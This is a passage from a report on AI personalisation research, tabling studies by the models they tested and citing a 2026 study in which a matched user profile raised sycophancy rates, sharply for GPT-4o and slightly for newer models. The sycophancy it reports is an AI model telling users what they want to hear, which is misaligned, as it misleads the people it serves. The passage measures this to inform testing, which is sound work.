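In December 2026, the strongest public models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. Most of the evidence on personalisation comes from older or smaller models than these.

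| Subject | Study | Newest or strongest models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting and selecting attributes | Zhang and colleagues | GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| How many records to supply | Liu and colleagues | Models with up to 27 billion parameters |
| Changes that events imply | HorizonBench | GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon |
| Bias towards using preferences | Jang and colleagues | Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.5 27B |
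| One preference in two situations | PairPref | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 |
| Selected sentences or full history | Hayashi and Shin | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6-terra |
| Users' own preferences about memory | *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 |
| Computer tasks for different users | Li, Cao and colleagues | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra |

None of these studies tested Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November. Only HorizonBench tested a Gemini 4 model, but each of its questions had one right answer, and no real user rated the replies.

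Some harms are much smaller in newer models. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, with and without a matched user profile. On medium-stakes questions, the profile raised GPT-4o's rate from 28.5% to 46.0%, but GPT-5.2's only from 6.3% to 8.9% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 0.2% to 0.7%. Error rates from older models may therefore greatly overstate those of current ones. But adding a profile can raise even a small rate, so a team should repeat the five-condition test whenever it changes the model.
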